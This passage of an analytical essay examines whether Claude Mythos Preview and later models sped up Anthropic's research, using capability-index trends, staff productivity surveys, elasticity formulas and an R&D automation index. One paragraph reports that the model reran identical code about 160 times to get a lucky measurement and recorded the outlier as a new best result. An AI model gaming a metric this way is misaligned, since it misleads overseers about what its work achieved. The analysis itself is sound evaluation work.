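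Anthropic concedes that looking only at positive claims introduces some bias. Checking the most impressive claims can only lower the estimate of AI's contribution, because it misses help that people failed to notice, such as a bug fixed overnight that would have held up a project for a week. A fairer test would trace AI's part in a random sample of recent improvements to the models. If that part often turned out larger than the staff had believed, this reason would be much weaker.

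Anthropic's policy refers to automated research or engineering, which also makes the distinction between discovery and execution less important. A model that reliably carries out human plans could contribute to a doubling without having an original idea. The follow-ups are still useful evidence against full automation. They are also indirect evidence about the bend, because if Mythos Preview had not made breakthroughs of its own, weaker models probably had not either. But Anthropic does not give the number of claims or describe any of them. A list with the first and final assessment of each would let outsiders judge how much the claims had shrunk.

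Fourth, staff reported getting about four times as much done with Mythos Preview as without AI, and Anthropic argues that this gain is far too little to double the pace of progress.

Anthropic based its overall verdict that the model had not met the threshold mainly on daily experience, rather than on any of these. After using Mythos Preview extensively, the company judged that the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. In one example from the card, after speeding up a program, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded one outlier as a new best result. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its supporting software.

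This experience is good evidence that the model cannot replace researchers, but weaker evidence that it does not speed up their work. Anthropic accepts that a model with narrower skills might speed up research a great deal, but says that skills strong enough to do so would be obvious to its staff. Its published examples come from reports of problems with Claude, so they show that serious mistakes occur, but not how often. Partners with access to Mythos Preview could measure the error rate by giving it ordinary research work. Anthropic was less confident in its verdict than for any earlier model, and called the basis of its judgment "inherently difficult" to make legible.

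### Other explanations for the jump

Outside commentators most often attribute the jump to the model's size. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, says Mythos Preview is above the trend because it is larger, and takes Opus 4.7's place on the trend line as support. The Forecasting AI Futures blogger cites leaked information about a new tier of models larger than the Opus line. On that view, the jump may be temporary, with progress slowing once Anthropic's computing budget returns to its own trend. But the blogger also notes that a training run of about 10²⁷ operations, a possible figure for this model, would be roughly in line with the industry's long-run growth in compute. Anthropic could still have been above its own trend, but there were no reliable public estimates of the compute used for its recent models.

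If the model's larger size caused the bend, Anthropic's denial holds but its explanation is incomplete. More compute isn't a research advance, although human research may have made the larger model practical. Anthropic does not discuss the model's size when it explains the bend. Outsiders could test whether size was the cause if they knew the training compute for each frontier model, even as a ratio to the one before.

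Anthropic could also have been catching up with competitors. Its trend includes only its own models, so adopting methods that competitors already used would steepen the trend even if the industry's frontier advanced no faster. Epoch AI's public frontier did keep its usual pace from December to June, which is consistent with this explanation. But Anthropic does not seem to have been far behind in April. According to Axios, Anthropic's own chart showed Opus 4.7 beating OpenAI's and Google's leading models on several key benchmarks, and Mythos Preview was stronger still. Since Mythos Preview was also ahead of competitors' models, catching up can hardly explain all of its lead over Anthropic's trend.

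Training may have favoured the skills that the index measures. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more for its internal benchmarks than for the tests Epoch AI runs. Agentic tasks, in which a model works with tools over many steps, are an obvious candidate for such optimisation, but scores on them also depend heavily on the software around the model. In Anthropic's hardest code-optimisation task, Mythos Preview made the program 399 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster with standard software and 427 times faster, more than Mythos Preview, with experimental software.

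Public benchmarks should help with this, but the available estimates are poor. According to the same post, the writer Ramez Naam used a Claude model to convert Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's public scale and found a less impressive jump. The blogger had not verified the conversion and noticed that one older model's score did not match the public figure, though most others did. Rescaling Anthropic's result also adds no new measurements. Epoch AI's frontier is better evidence. It advanced steadily through June, which suggests that industry-wide progress had not sharply accelerated, but the blogger points out that Anthropic's progress could still have sped up.

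Finally, Mythos Preview may be an outlier. Nine points are too few to rule that out, and the method Anthropic borrowed from often finds bends in simulated data that contain none. The Forecasting AI Futures blogger considers an outlier the likely explanation.

The explanations predict different things about the models that follow:

| Cause of the jump | Expected scores afterwards | Most useful evidence |
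|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Opus models stay on the old line; Mythos models run parallel, several points higher | Training compute for each model |
| Catching up | Anthropic's rise slows to the industry's pace | All companies' models on the same tests |
| Training for certain tasks | Large gains on those tasks, ordinary gains elsewhere | Scores on tests that Anthropic did not choose |
| Chance | The next Mythos model falls back towards the old line | Results for several more models |
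| AI speeding up research | Models of every size pull further away from the old line | Records of AI's part in each advance |

Opus 4.7 returned to the old trend line within days, which best fits the explanations based on size or chance. This doesn't rule out an effect of AI, because Mythos Preview had so little time to contribute to Opus 4.7. Anthropic may also have used Mythos Preview's outputs to train Opus 4.7, in which case AI helped to some extent even though Opus 4.7 is on the trend.

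The slope ratio does not reflect this return to the trend because Anthropic counts only models that set a record. That rule excluded both Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic (2026) concluded in the Opus 4.8 system card, dated 28 May, that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. At the old pace, no model on the trend could have set a new record until about September. Until then, a jump caused by chance would have kept its full effect on the slope ratio, however many ordinary models Anthropic released.

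## Anthropic's fourfold productivity survey: from staff output to the pace of progress

One of Anthropic's four reasons for denying that AI had doubled its pace of progress was a calculation from a staff survey. Staff reported a productivity uplift of about four, meaning that they got about four times as much work done with AI as without it. From this, the company estimated a progress multiplier below two, meaning that AI's help made AI capability as a whole advance less than twice as fast. An outsider would have to check both the survey figure and the conversion.

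### What the staff reported

For the April system card, Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Claude Mythos Preview than with no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n answers, and a few huge estimates raise it less than they raise an ordinary average. Answers of 2, 4 and 8 have a geometric mean of 4 and an ordinary average of 4.7.

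*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June essay on AI's part in the company's research, gives more detail. It describes a March poll, apparently the same survey, of 130 people across the research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. In April, Anthropic had called the result consistent with its own experience. By June it expected that the true uplift had been somewhat lower, because many respondents might not have thought carefully about biases or about exactly what the question meant. It still found it plausible that many of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

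Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, compares the fourfold figure with a February survey in which staff put their uplift from Claude Opus 4.6 at a median of 2x and a mean of 2.5x. He calculates that the reported uplift was growing about sixteenfold a year. The comparison is loose because only 16 people answered in February, their estimates ranged from 30% to 700% more output, and Todd compares an arithmetic mean with a geometric one.

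### From output to progress

Research needs compute as well as staff time. A researcher with four times as many ideas ready to test still has the same number of chips, and Anthropic notes that promising ideas need testing at scale before anyone can rely on them.

One experiment in the June essay illustrates the problem. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the agents had sped up the small-scale research while the costlier work at production scale remained.

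Economists describe this kind of relationship with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input, with other inputs held fixed. If the elasticity of progress to researcher output is 0.2, then 1% more output from researchers brings 0.2% faster progress. The simplest formula keeps the elasticity, e, the same at every level of uplift:

progress multiplier = uplift^e

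The April card gives neither Anthropic's elasticity nor its formula, so a constant e is an assumption. Under that assumption, e can be calculated from Anthropic's estimate in the card that doubling the pace through staff productivity would take an uplift roughly ten times the one it observed, or about fortyfold. If 40^e = 2, then e is about 0.19. A fourfold uplift gives 4^0.19, or about 1.3, so AI would have made Anthropic's progress about 30% faster.

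Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, arrives at a much larger effect in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He reasons that if everyone at a company worked X times faster and the company also had X times as much compute for experiments, its research would go X times faster. He then divides the effect between the two inputs, with an exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. If labour becomes four times faster and compute stays the same, research on algorithms speeds up by 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times. He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms. The other third comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not make any larger. This gives

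progress multiplier = ⅔ × uplift^0.55 + ⅓

For a fourfold uplift, the result is about 1.75. A single power curve through the same point has an exponent e of about 0.40 and gives a doubling of the pace of progress at an uplift of 5.6. Greenblatt's own formula gives a doubling at 5.3, so the single power is a fair approximation over this range. He also cites the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which he understands to require an uplift of about 8 for a doubling.

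| Estimate | Uplift that doubles progress | Implied e | Progress multiplier at an uplift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 40 | 0.19 | 1.3 |
| AI Futures Project, on Greenblatt's understanding | about 8 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Greenblatt, as a single power | 5.6 | 0.40 | 1.75 |

A fourfold uplift doubles the pace of progress when e is 0.5, since 4^0.5 = 2. All three estimates of e are lower, which is consistent with Anthropic's view that an uplift of 4 is not enough, but they imply different margins. Uplift could still grow tenfold before the pace doubled on Anthropic's estimate, but only by a third on Greenblatt's. If uplift really rose sixteenfold a year, as in Todd's comparison, the pace would reach double after about ten months on Anthropic's estimate and about five weeks on Greenblatt's. Two surveys are far too few for a forecast, but they show that even a tenfold margin may not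 last long.

### How firm the conversion is

Greenblatt is unsure of his exponent for labour and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Putting those values into his formula changes the verdict:

| Labour exponent | Progress multiplier at an uplift of 4 | Uplift that doubles progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.75 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

At the top of his range, an uplift of 4 would already have more than doubled Anthropic's pace.

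Greenblatt is very sceptical that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of 40. At that uplift, his formula gives progress more than five times as fast. But his method can produce a number close to Anthropic's with different inputs. In the round-number example in Anthropic's policy, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so algorithms account for half of progress instead of two-thirds. With that split and a labour exponent of 0.3, progress doubles at an uplift of about 39. Anthropic may have reasoned quite differently, but its figure is consistent with his method if cautious values are used for both the algorithmic share of progress and the labour exponent, which are uncertain.

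Greenblatt and Anthropic may disagree partly because they are considering different time spans. Greenblatt calculates the immediate effect on the pace of research and leaves out diminishing returns, the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find as research advances. Anthropic mentions diminishing returns when it explains why doubled productivity would not double progress. If it included them in its elasticity, its figure should be lower than Greenblatt's for the same staff and chips.

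The assumption that e is constant could also be wrong. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit its overall speed. Suppose staff work takes 51% of the time behind each advance and waiting for experiments takes the other 49%. A 40-fold uplift cuts the staff work to about 1% of the original time, so each advance takes about half as long and the pace of progress doubles, as in Anthropic's estimate. A fourfold uplift cuts the staff work to about 13%, so each advance takes 62% of the original time and progress is 1.6 times as fast.

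Anthropic's published estimate therefore fits a current multiplier of 1.3 or 1.6, depending on the shape of the curve. In the Amdahl example, higher staff productivity alone could never much more than double the pace of progress, because the experiments would still take the same time. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing its elasticity, the formula, and the data behind them.

The conversion also helps assess whether AI caused the bend in Anthropic's capability trend before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview came too late to help with most of the research behind the bend, so the February survey matters more here than the fourfold figure. An uplift of 2.5 gives a progress multiplier of about 1.2 with Anthropic's e and 1.4 with Greenblatt's formula. Even a labour exponent of 0.7 gives only 1.6, below the smallest slope ratio Anthropic reported, 1.86. Todd also concludes that the uplift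 from Opus 4.6 was too small to have caused the jump. This supports Anthropic's attribution better than the argument in its card does. AI could still have caused part of the bend, or all of it if the true change in slope was smaller than Anthropic measured.

The same arithmetic suggests that if uplift rose from 2.5 to 4 when staff moved from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the pace of progress would rise by about 9% with Anthropic's e and 23% with Greenblatt's formula. Either rise would be hard to detect in a capability trend if the uncertainty were as wide as Epoch AI's for the 2024 change.

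### Different meanings of fourfold productivity

Greenblatt's conversion applies to what he calls serial labour acceleration. A value of 4 means that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having all its technical employees work four times as fast without it, including in meetings, reading and deciding what to try next, as well as coding. His parallel labour acceleration compares AI with a larger staff of equally skilled people. He considers a parallel acceleration of 4 worth much less than a serial acceleration of 4. Four times as many people have to coordinate, and they cannot work simultaneously on steps that depend on one another.

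People answering a survey may have something narrower in mind. Without AI, an engineer might spend 24 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and 16 on meetings, reviews and planning. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the same work takes 3 + 16 = 19 hours, and the engineer's uplift is about 2.1. An engineer who thinks mainly of coding when answering would report something closer to 8.

AI also leads people to take on work they would otherwise have skipped. In April, according to Anthropic, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Measured by human working time, doing four years of work in one month is a 48-fold uplift. But Anthropic says the fixes would not have happened without Claude, so the company would otherwise have lived with the errors rather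 than had someone work on them for four years.

Anthropic addressed this by asking about projects people would have worked on regardless. The question still measured each person's own output, and a company does not speed up by the average of its employees' gains. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck, and that its staff produce far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue. An engineer who writes four times as much code and then waits for a reviewer can truthfully report a fourfold uplift while the project speeds up by much less.

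So the 4 in the survey and the 4 in Greenblatt's formula are probably different quantities. If the survey figure corresponds to a serial acceleration below 4, the formula gives a progress multiplier below 1.75, and Anthropic's "order of magnitude" becomes easier to accept. Greenblatt thinks it is fair enough if Anthropic only meant that progress might double once staff report an uplift of 40 on a loosely worded survey, but he thinks the company should say so.

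### Self-reports and measurements

A 2025 trial by METR gives good reason to doubt people's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had shortened their work by 20%. Todd cites this finding as a reason to doubt the fourfold figure, and Anthropic cites METR's research in explaining why the true uplift was probably lower.

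The trial is weak evidence of how useful Mythos Preview is, since the developers used much weaker tools from early 2025. Its more relevant finding is that they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 ÷ 0.80). If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their true uplift would be about 2.7 rather than 4, and Greenblatt's formula would give a progress multiplier of 1.5. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether the error carries over to other people and better tools. The error could be smaller for staff who have used such tools every day for a year, or larger because, as Todd points out, the survey favoured those who use AI most.

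Greenblatt's best guess for the actual serial acceleration at Anthropic is much lower, at about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. He thinks well-informed employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. With his formula, an uplift of 1.55 makes progress about 1.2 times as fast. Todd gets the same multiplier from an uplift of 1.6, but he takes that figure from Greenblatt, so the agreement adds little evidence. Greenblatt says his guess has low confidence and low precision. Like the estimates of Anthropic's staff, it is a judgment, and he made it with less access to the company.

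If he came to believe the serial acceleration was fourfold, he would cut his median estimate of the time until AI can automate coding from four years to about 1.3. He therefore objects to a company publishing such a figure with so little explanation, especially for a model that outsiders cannot use. He asks for the exact question, how long respondents spent on it, and what senior staff estimated, and would prefer a third party to run the same survey at several companies. He would poll employees who understand the different kinds of uplift rather than a random sample. This would reduce confusion about the question, but those employees may also share assumptions about where AI is heading, so it would be worth polling a random sample as well.

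A survey can't replace an experiment. To measure uplift, Anthropic could repeat METR's trial on its own work by withholding its newest models from randomly chosen tasks for a few weeks. It could also check how the number of completed experiments changed whenever its internal AI tools went down. Estimating the elasticity requires different data, such as the progress of research teams whose computing budgets changed while their staff stayed the same. Without such data, the progress multiplier would remain uncertain even if the uplift were known exactly.

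### Share of code and share of research

Anthropic publishes other measures of AI's part in its work, and they are large enough to be mistaken for evidence of a doubling. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

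Claude's share of the code does not by itself determine how much more gets done. If engineers write as much as before and Claude adds four lines for every one of theirs, Claude's share is 80% and the total is five times as large. Its share is also 80% if it writes four-fifths of the code in place of the engineers and the total stays the same.

The eightfold rise in code shows that the total did grow, but it measures quantity, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In another post, Redwood Research argued that even if AI writes 90% of the code, engineers probably become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. The eightfold rise in code, the fourfold rise in self-reported output, and Greenblatt's figure of 1.55 can therefore all be true of the same company in the same months.

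In September, Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the index rates research and engineering tasks on a scale from Epoch AI, from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. For August 2026, Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. It put more than 90% at AL3 or above and none at AL5.

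Anthropic's method relied heavily on its own models. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. Anthropic sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated that contribution.

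A second model judges the evidence that the first gathered, but it will not correct the first model's errors if both tend to overrate what AI does or to miss decisions that people made in conversation and never wrote down. People who know the work could rate a random sample of the 378 narrowest categories without seeing Claude's ratings, and a model from another company could rate the rest. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic thinks other developers could produce the same index, with third parties validating the results.

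Even perfect ratings would not give a progress multiplier. Suppose each share of tasks took the same share of staff time before AI, and the 26% that Claude leads now take people no time. Another 64% are collaborative, and the remaining 10% take as long as before. If collaboration saved no time, the same work would take 74% as long, an uplift of 1.35. If AI made the collaborative work twice as fast, the uplift would be 2.4, and if four times as fast, 3.8. Greenblatt's formula converts these uplifts into progress multipliers from about 1.1 to 1.7. The result depends much more on the speed of the collaborative work, which the index does not measure, than on the 26%.

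The rise from under 1% to 26% within six months could reflect only a modest improvement in Claude. A task moves from AL3 to AL4 when a person goes from directing it closely to supervising it, and many tasks may have been just short of that line in February. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The figures are good evidence that staff delegate far more than they did, but the index doesn't measure speed.

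The work that people still do may also matter more than its share of the total suggests. Someone who picks the wrong experiment wastes the compute spent on it, however quickly Claude writes the code. Anthropic tested this kind of judgment on 129 moments from real work sessions where a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the human's. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude can often improve on a poor decision but seldom on a good one, so people probably still contribute a good deal by choosing what to work on.

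*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) separates the extent of automation from its effects on AI progress and proposes metrics for each. One metric is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as compute, instead of to staff. Anthropic's code share and its index both measure the extent of automation. Tom's Hardware notes that the June essay has no breakdown of how much of the recent capability gain came from AI improving AI and how much came from compute, data and human-led research. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the essay a "bait and switch", arguing that it showed people directing faster coding, not a system improving itself. His objection is fair against any claim of full automation, but Anthropic's threshold does not require that.

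Anthropic did address the effect on pace in its Risk Report of August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. With Anthropic's low elasticity, that could be true even if staff uplift had grown severalfold since March. With Greenblatt's formula, it could be true only if the true uplift was still below about 5.

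Outsiders still depend on what the company chooses to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET, says public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosure. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic has said it will embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to its systems and data comparable to its employees'. With that access, they could re-rate a sample of the index's tasks, run the randomised trial, and check the elasticity, which is the least documented number in Anthropic's calculation and the one its margin depends on most.

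## Claude Mythos 5 and its successors: no further bend in the trend

In April, Anthropic had argued that a trend line ending at Claude Mythos Preview could not show that model's own effect on research. Any such effect could appear only in the scores of later models. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 set no records, so Claude Mythos 5 was the first later model to advance Anthropic's frontier. The company released it on 9 June alongside Claude Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards.

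Anthropic scored Mythos 5 at 161.29 (95% interval 157.32 to 165.39) on the AECI, its internal capability index, compared with 158.91 (156.19 to 162.84) for the highest-scoring version of Mythos Preview. The gain of 2.4 points is almost exactly what the old trend would have produced in the nine weeks between the two announcements. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had shifted the trend line up once and that progress had then continued at the old slope. If Mythos Preview had started a compounding acceleration, with each model's gains feeding into the next, Anthropic would have expected Mythos 5 to land even further above the old line than Mythos Preview had.

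### Why June was a better test than April

Staff had used an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, so it could have contributed to Anthropic's research for 15 weeks before Mythos 5 came out, compared with only seven weeks before Opus 4.7. In April, the company could say only that people had caused the jump, but by June it could check whether Mythos Preview was producing another one.

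The check is weaker than the dates suggest, because work on a model starts long before its release. Anthropic does not say when it began training Mythos 5 or settled on its methods. If it had chosen most of those methods by March, Mythos Preview could have helped only with the last stages, such as fine-tuning and testing. One would expect the straight line in June whether Mythos Preview had no effect on the pace of research or a large effect that had not yet reached a finished model.

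Later models are better in this respect. Anthropic gives a knowledge cutoff (the date of the latest training data) of May 2026 for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, and June 2026 for Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September. So at least part of both models' training took place after staff had worked with Mythos Preview for months. The cutoffs don't show when researchers developed the methods, but a reviewer inside the company could look that up. A dated list of the main advances in each model would make the test much stronger.

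### What a gain of 2.4 points can show

The central estimate, a gain of 2.38 points in 63 days, is a pace of 13.8 points a year, very close to the old trend of 13.6. But the old pace and a doubled pace of about 27 points a year differ little over 63 days. The old pace predicts a gain of 2.3 points and the doubled pace predicts 4.7, while the interval for Mythos 5's score alone is 8 points wide.

The intervals extend about 4.0 points either side of the score for Mythos 5 and 3.3 for Mythos Preview. If the errors in the two scores are independent, they combine by their squares, so the gain is uncertain by √(4.0² + 3.3²), or 5.2 points either way. The true gain could then be anything from −2.8 to +7.6 points, or about −16.5 to +44 points a year. That range includes a decline, a doubling and a tripling.

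With normally distributed errors of this size, the observed gain is only about 1.5 times as likely at the old pace as at the doubled pace. Someone who initially gave a doubling a 50% chance should still give it about 40%.

The errors are probably not independent, however, because Anthropic's intervals come from refitting the index with some benchmarks left out. If leaving out a few coding tests lowers both models' scores by two points, the gap between them stays the same. The more the errors move together, the more precisely the scores determine the gain. A correlation measures this, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that always move in step:

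| Correlation between the two errors | 95% interval for the annual pace |
|---|---|
| 0 | −16.5 to 44 points |
| 0.5 | −8 to 35 points |
| 0.8 | 0 to 28 points |
| 0.9 | 3 to 24 points |

A doubled pace falls outside the interval only if the correlation is above about 0.82. Anthropic doesn't publish the correlation, but the later cards show that new data lowered Mythos 5's score from 161.3 to 159.5 and Opus 5's from 162.1 to 160.7 between July and September. The gap between them changed by only 0.4 points. This suggests that the models share much of their error, although one pair of scores isn't enough to tell whether the correlation is 0.6 or 0.9. Anthropic could resolve this, without revealing anything about its benchmarks, by subtracting the two scores within each of its 100 refits and publishing the interval for the difference.

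Other errors would remain. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with the best of several versions of Mythos Preview, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. The true gain may therefore be larger than 2.4 points, and every extra point would add almost 6 points a year to the pace. By September, Anthropic had increased the number of benchmarks behind Mythos 5's score from 67 to 97, but the interval had widened from 8.1 to 9.2 points, presumably because few of the added benchmarks were hard enough to measure such a strong model.

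A longer period helps more. In the September edition of the index, Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, a gain of 2.5 points over Mythos 5 in 84 days. With the June gain, the total is 4.9 points in 147 days, or about 12 a year. A doubled pace would have produced 11 points in those 147 days. Even with independent errors, the interval now runs from about −4 to 28 points a year, so a doubled pace is only just inside it. The result is more than five times as likely at the old pace as at the doubled one, which would lower a 50% prior probability of a doubling to about 15%. This calculation ignores any error from combining gains from two editions of the index, but the evidence against a doubling that began in April was still much better in September than in June.

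### Above the trend and on it

In its discussion of the index, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 departs from the historical trend. In the same card's summary, however, it places the model "on the expected trendline", and in the conclusion it says the model remains on the established trend. These descriptions refer to different lines. The line through the models before Mythos Preview passes almost six points below Mythos 5, while a parallel line through Mythos Preview passes almost exactly through Mythos 5.

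In June, the height of that second line was based on Mythos Preview alone. To call the line established, Anthropic had to assume that the jump was a one-time shift, which Mythos 5 was supposed to help test. Readers of the summary alone would not learn that the model was well above the trend the company had followed since Claude 3 Opus.

On the index, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are about the same distance above the old line, so the scores show a single jump. In the card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as showing a "similarly-sized jump" to that of Mythos Preview, which is also easy to misread as a second jump on top of the first. A second jump of that size would have put Mythos 5 nearly 12 points above the line, which would have been strong evidence of acceleration.

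Anthropic describes the result as inconsistent with compounding acceleration, but its threshold would be met by a doubling of the pace, even one that didn't compound. If progress had continued at twice the old pace after April, Mythos 5 would have scored about 8 points above the old line instead of 6, a difference too small to detect given the error bars. The June score is therefore stronger evidence against compounding acceleration than against a constant, doubled pace.

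### How long one jump affects the pace

Anthropic added Mythos 5 to its slope calculation as a new frontier point but did not report the new slope ratio. A rough substitute is the average pace since 5 February, when the company released Opus 4.6. It combines the earlier estimate that Mythos Preview scored 8.1 points above the old line's February level with the gains since April:

| Latest model | Days since 5 February | Points gained | Points a year | Compared with the old pace |
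|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 61 | 8.1 | 48 | 3.6 times |
| Mythos 5 | 124 | 10.5 | 31 | 2.3 times |
| Mythos 5.1 | 208 | 13.0 | 23 | 1.7 times |

The ratio falls as time passes after the jump, although the slope after the jump hardly changes. A one-time shift of 5.8 points makes the pace look at least doubled over any period of up to five months that includes it. Anthropic's policy does not specify the period over which to measure a doubling, so the same scores could satisfy the pace condition in June and fail it in September. Anthropic's cards use the word "sustained", but this helps only if the company also states how many months count as sustained.

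By September, Anthropic was calling the jump "a one-time event" that had moved the whole line upward without permanently speeding up progress. The scores since April support this description of the past, but they are weak evidence of how often such jumps will happen. With one 5.8-point jump a year, annual progress would be about 1.4 times the old rate, and with two or three it would be about double. Five months without a second jump would be expected if the first was unique, but it would also be unsurprising if jumps came once a year.

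### What Opus 5 adds

In the July card, Anthropic scored Opus 5 at 162.1 (interval 158.0 to 167.3), which made it nominally the highest-scoring model so far. It was also the first Opus model above the old trend. Anthropic did not interpret this as a further change of slope, but it called the picture "not conclusive" and promised to keep watching.

Opus 5 helps distinguish between explanations for the April jump. Chance was already less likely because Mythos 5 had not dropped back towards the old line, although an index that happens to favour Mythos models could have kept both scores high. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic offers Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5 and that it runs faster. This suggests a smaller model, though price and speed are only rough guides to size. Opus 5 also scored above the old line, which counts against size as the only cause of the jump.

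The remaining explanations are harder to separate. Methods that people developed for Mythos models may have carried over to Opus 5, a smaller model. Anthropic also trained Opus 5 partly on synthetic data from other models, and if Mythos models produced that data, Opus 5 may have gained some of their ability from it. AI assistance may also have sped up the research behind Opus 5. Opus 5 caught up with the Mythos models without pulling far ahead, which fits the first two explanations better than a growing acceleration.

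The Opus series on its own, though, bent sharply upward. If Opus 4.8 was exactly on the old line on 28 May, Opus 5 gained about 7 points in eight weeks, more than three times the old pace. This gain doesn't appear in the frontier calculation because the Mythos models had already reached that level. That is reasonable for measuring Anthropic's best models, but it means cheaper models can improve rapidly without changing the official trend. Cheaper models could affect research speed too, since staff can run more copies of them on the same chips.

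Anthropic also left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation, apparently because its score was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. By that standard, it should also have left out Mythos 5, whose interval overlaps heavily with Mythos Preview's. Yet in September it called Opus 5 "our previous frontier". Leaving Opus 5 out probably didn't favour the company. Opus 5 came 45 days after Mythos 5 and scored only 0.8 points higher, so including it would have flattened the recent line. Still, a fixed rule published in advance would be better than deciding model by model.

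A bigger gap concerns unreleased models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported on 14 August that the company had developed a model more capable than Mythos 5. Its source was Anthropic's August Risk Report, which covers the company's models as of 15 July, so Model 2 presumably existed by then. In the September card, Anthropic confirms that Mythos 5.1 is a different model and that it has no plans to release Model 2, but it does not give Model 2's score on the index. A lead of just 2.7 points over Mythos 5 in mid-July would have matched a doubled pace since June. The threshold concerns the company's progress, whether or not it releases the resulting models, so an outsider also needs the scores and dates of unreleased models.

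### Research tasks that no longer rule anything out

By June, Anthropic's best models had passed nearly all the marks in its automated research tasks:

| Task | Mark and equivalent human effort | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level program | 300 times, 40 hours | 399 | 431 | 449 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times, 4 to 8 hours | 61 | 70 | 69 |
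| Forecasting a time series (lower is better) | error of 5.3, 40 hours | 4.55 | 4.51 | 5.68 |
| Controlling a four-legged robot | score of 12, 4 hours | 30.9 | 29.5 | 31.3 |
| Writing a compiler | 90% of tests, 40 hours | 77% | 85% | 81% |

Passing these tasks does not show that a model can substantially speed up research, because the tasks have clear scores and quick feedback, while researchers often have to decide what is worth measuring.

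In June, Anthropic acknowledged that the suite could no longer show that its models were below the threshold, but still cited the tasks as a further sign that progress was on trend. In July, it stopped citing them as evidence and added a harder version of the training task, which starts from code that is already well optimised. Mythos 5 made that code 8.4 times faster and Opus 5 made it 14.2 times faster, so both had already passed the fourfold mark when the new test was introduced. Anthropic did not run the suite for Mythos 5.1.

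The training task also shows how a technical fault can distort a trend. In June, Anthropic discovered that the test had run on whichever type of processor was available, which affected the measured speed-ups. After rerunning it on fixed hardware, the company raised Mythos Preview's result from a 42-fold to a 61-fold speed-up but left Opus 4.6's almost unchanged at about 31-fold. The ratio between the two models' results rose from 1.4 to 2. Mythos 5's corrected result was 14% higher than Mythos Preview's corrected result, but 64% higher than its original one. Because the error differed between models, it could have hidden a bend in the trend or created a false one.

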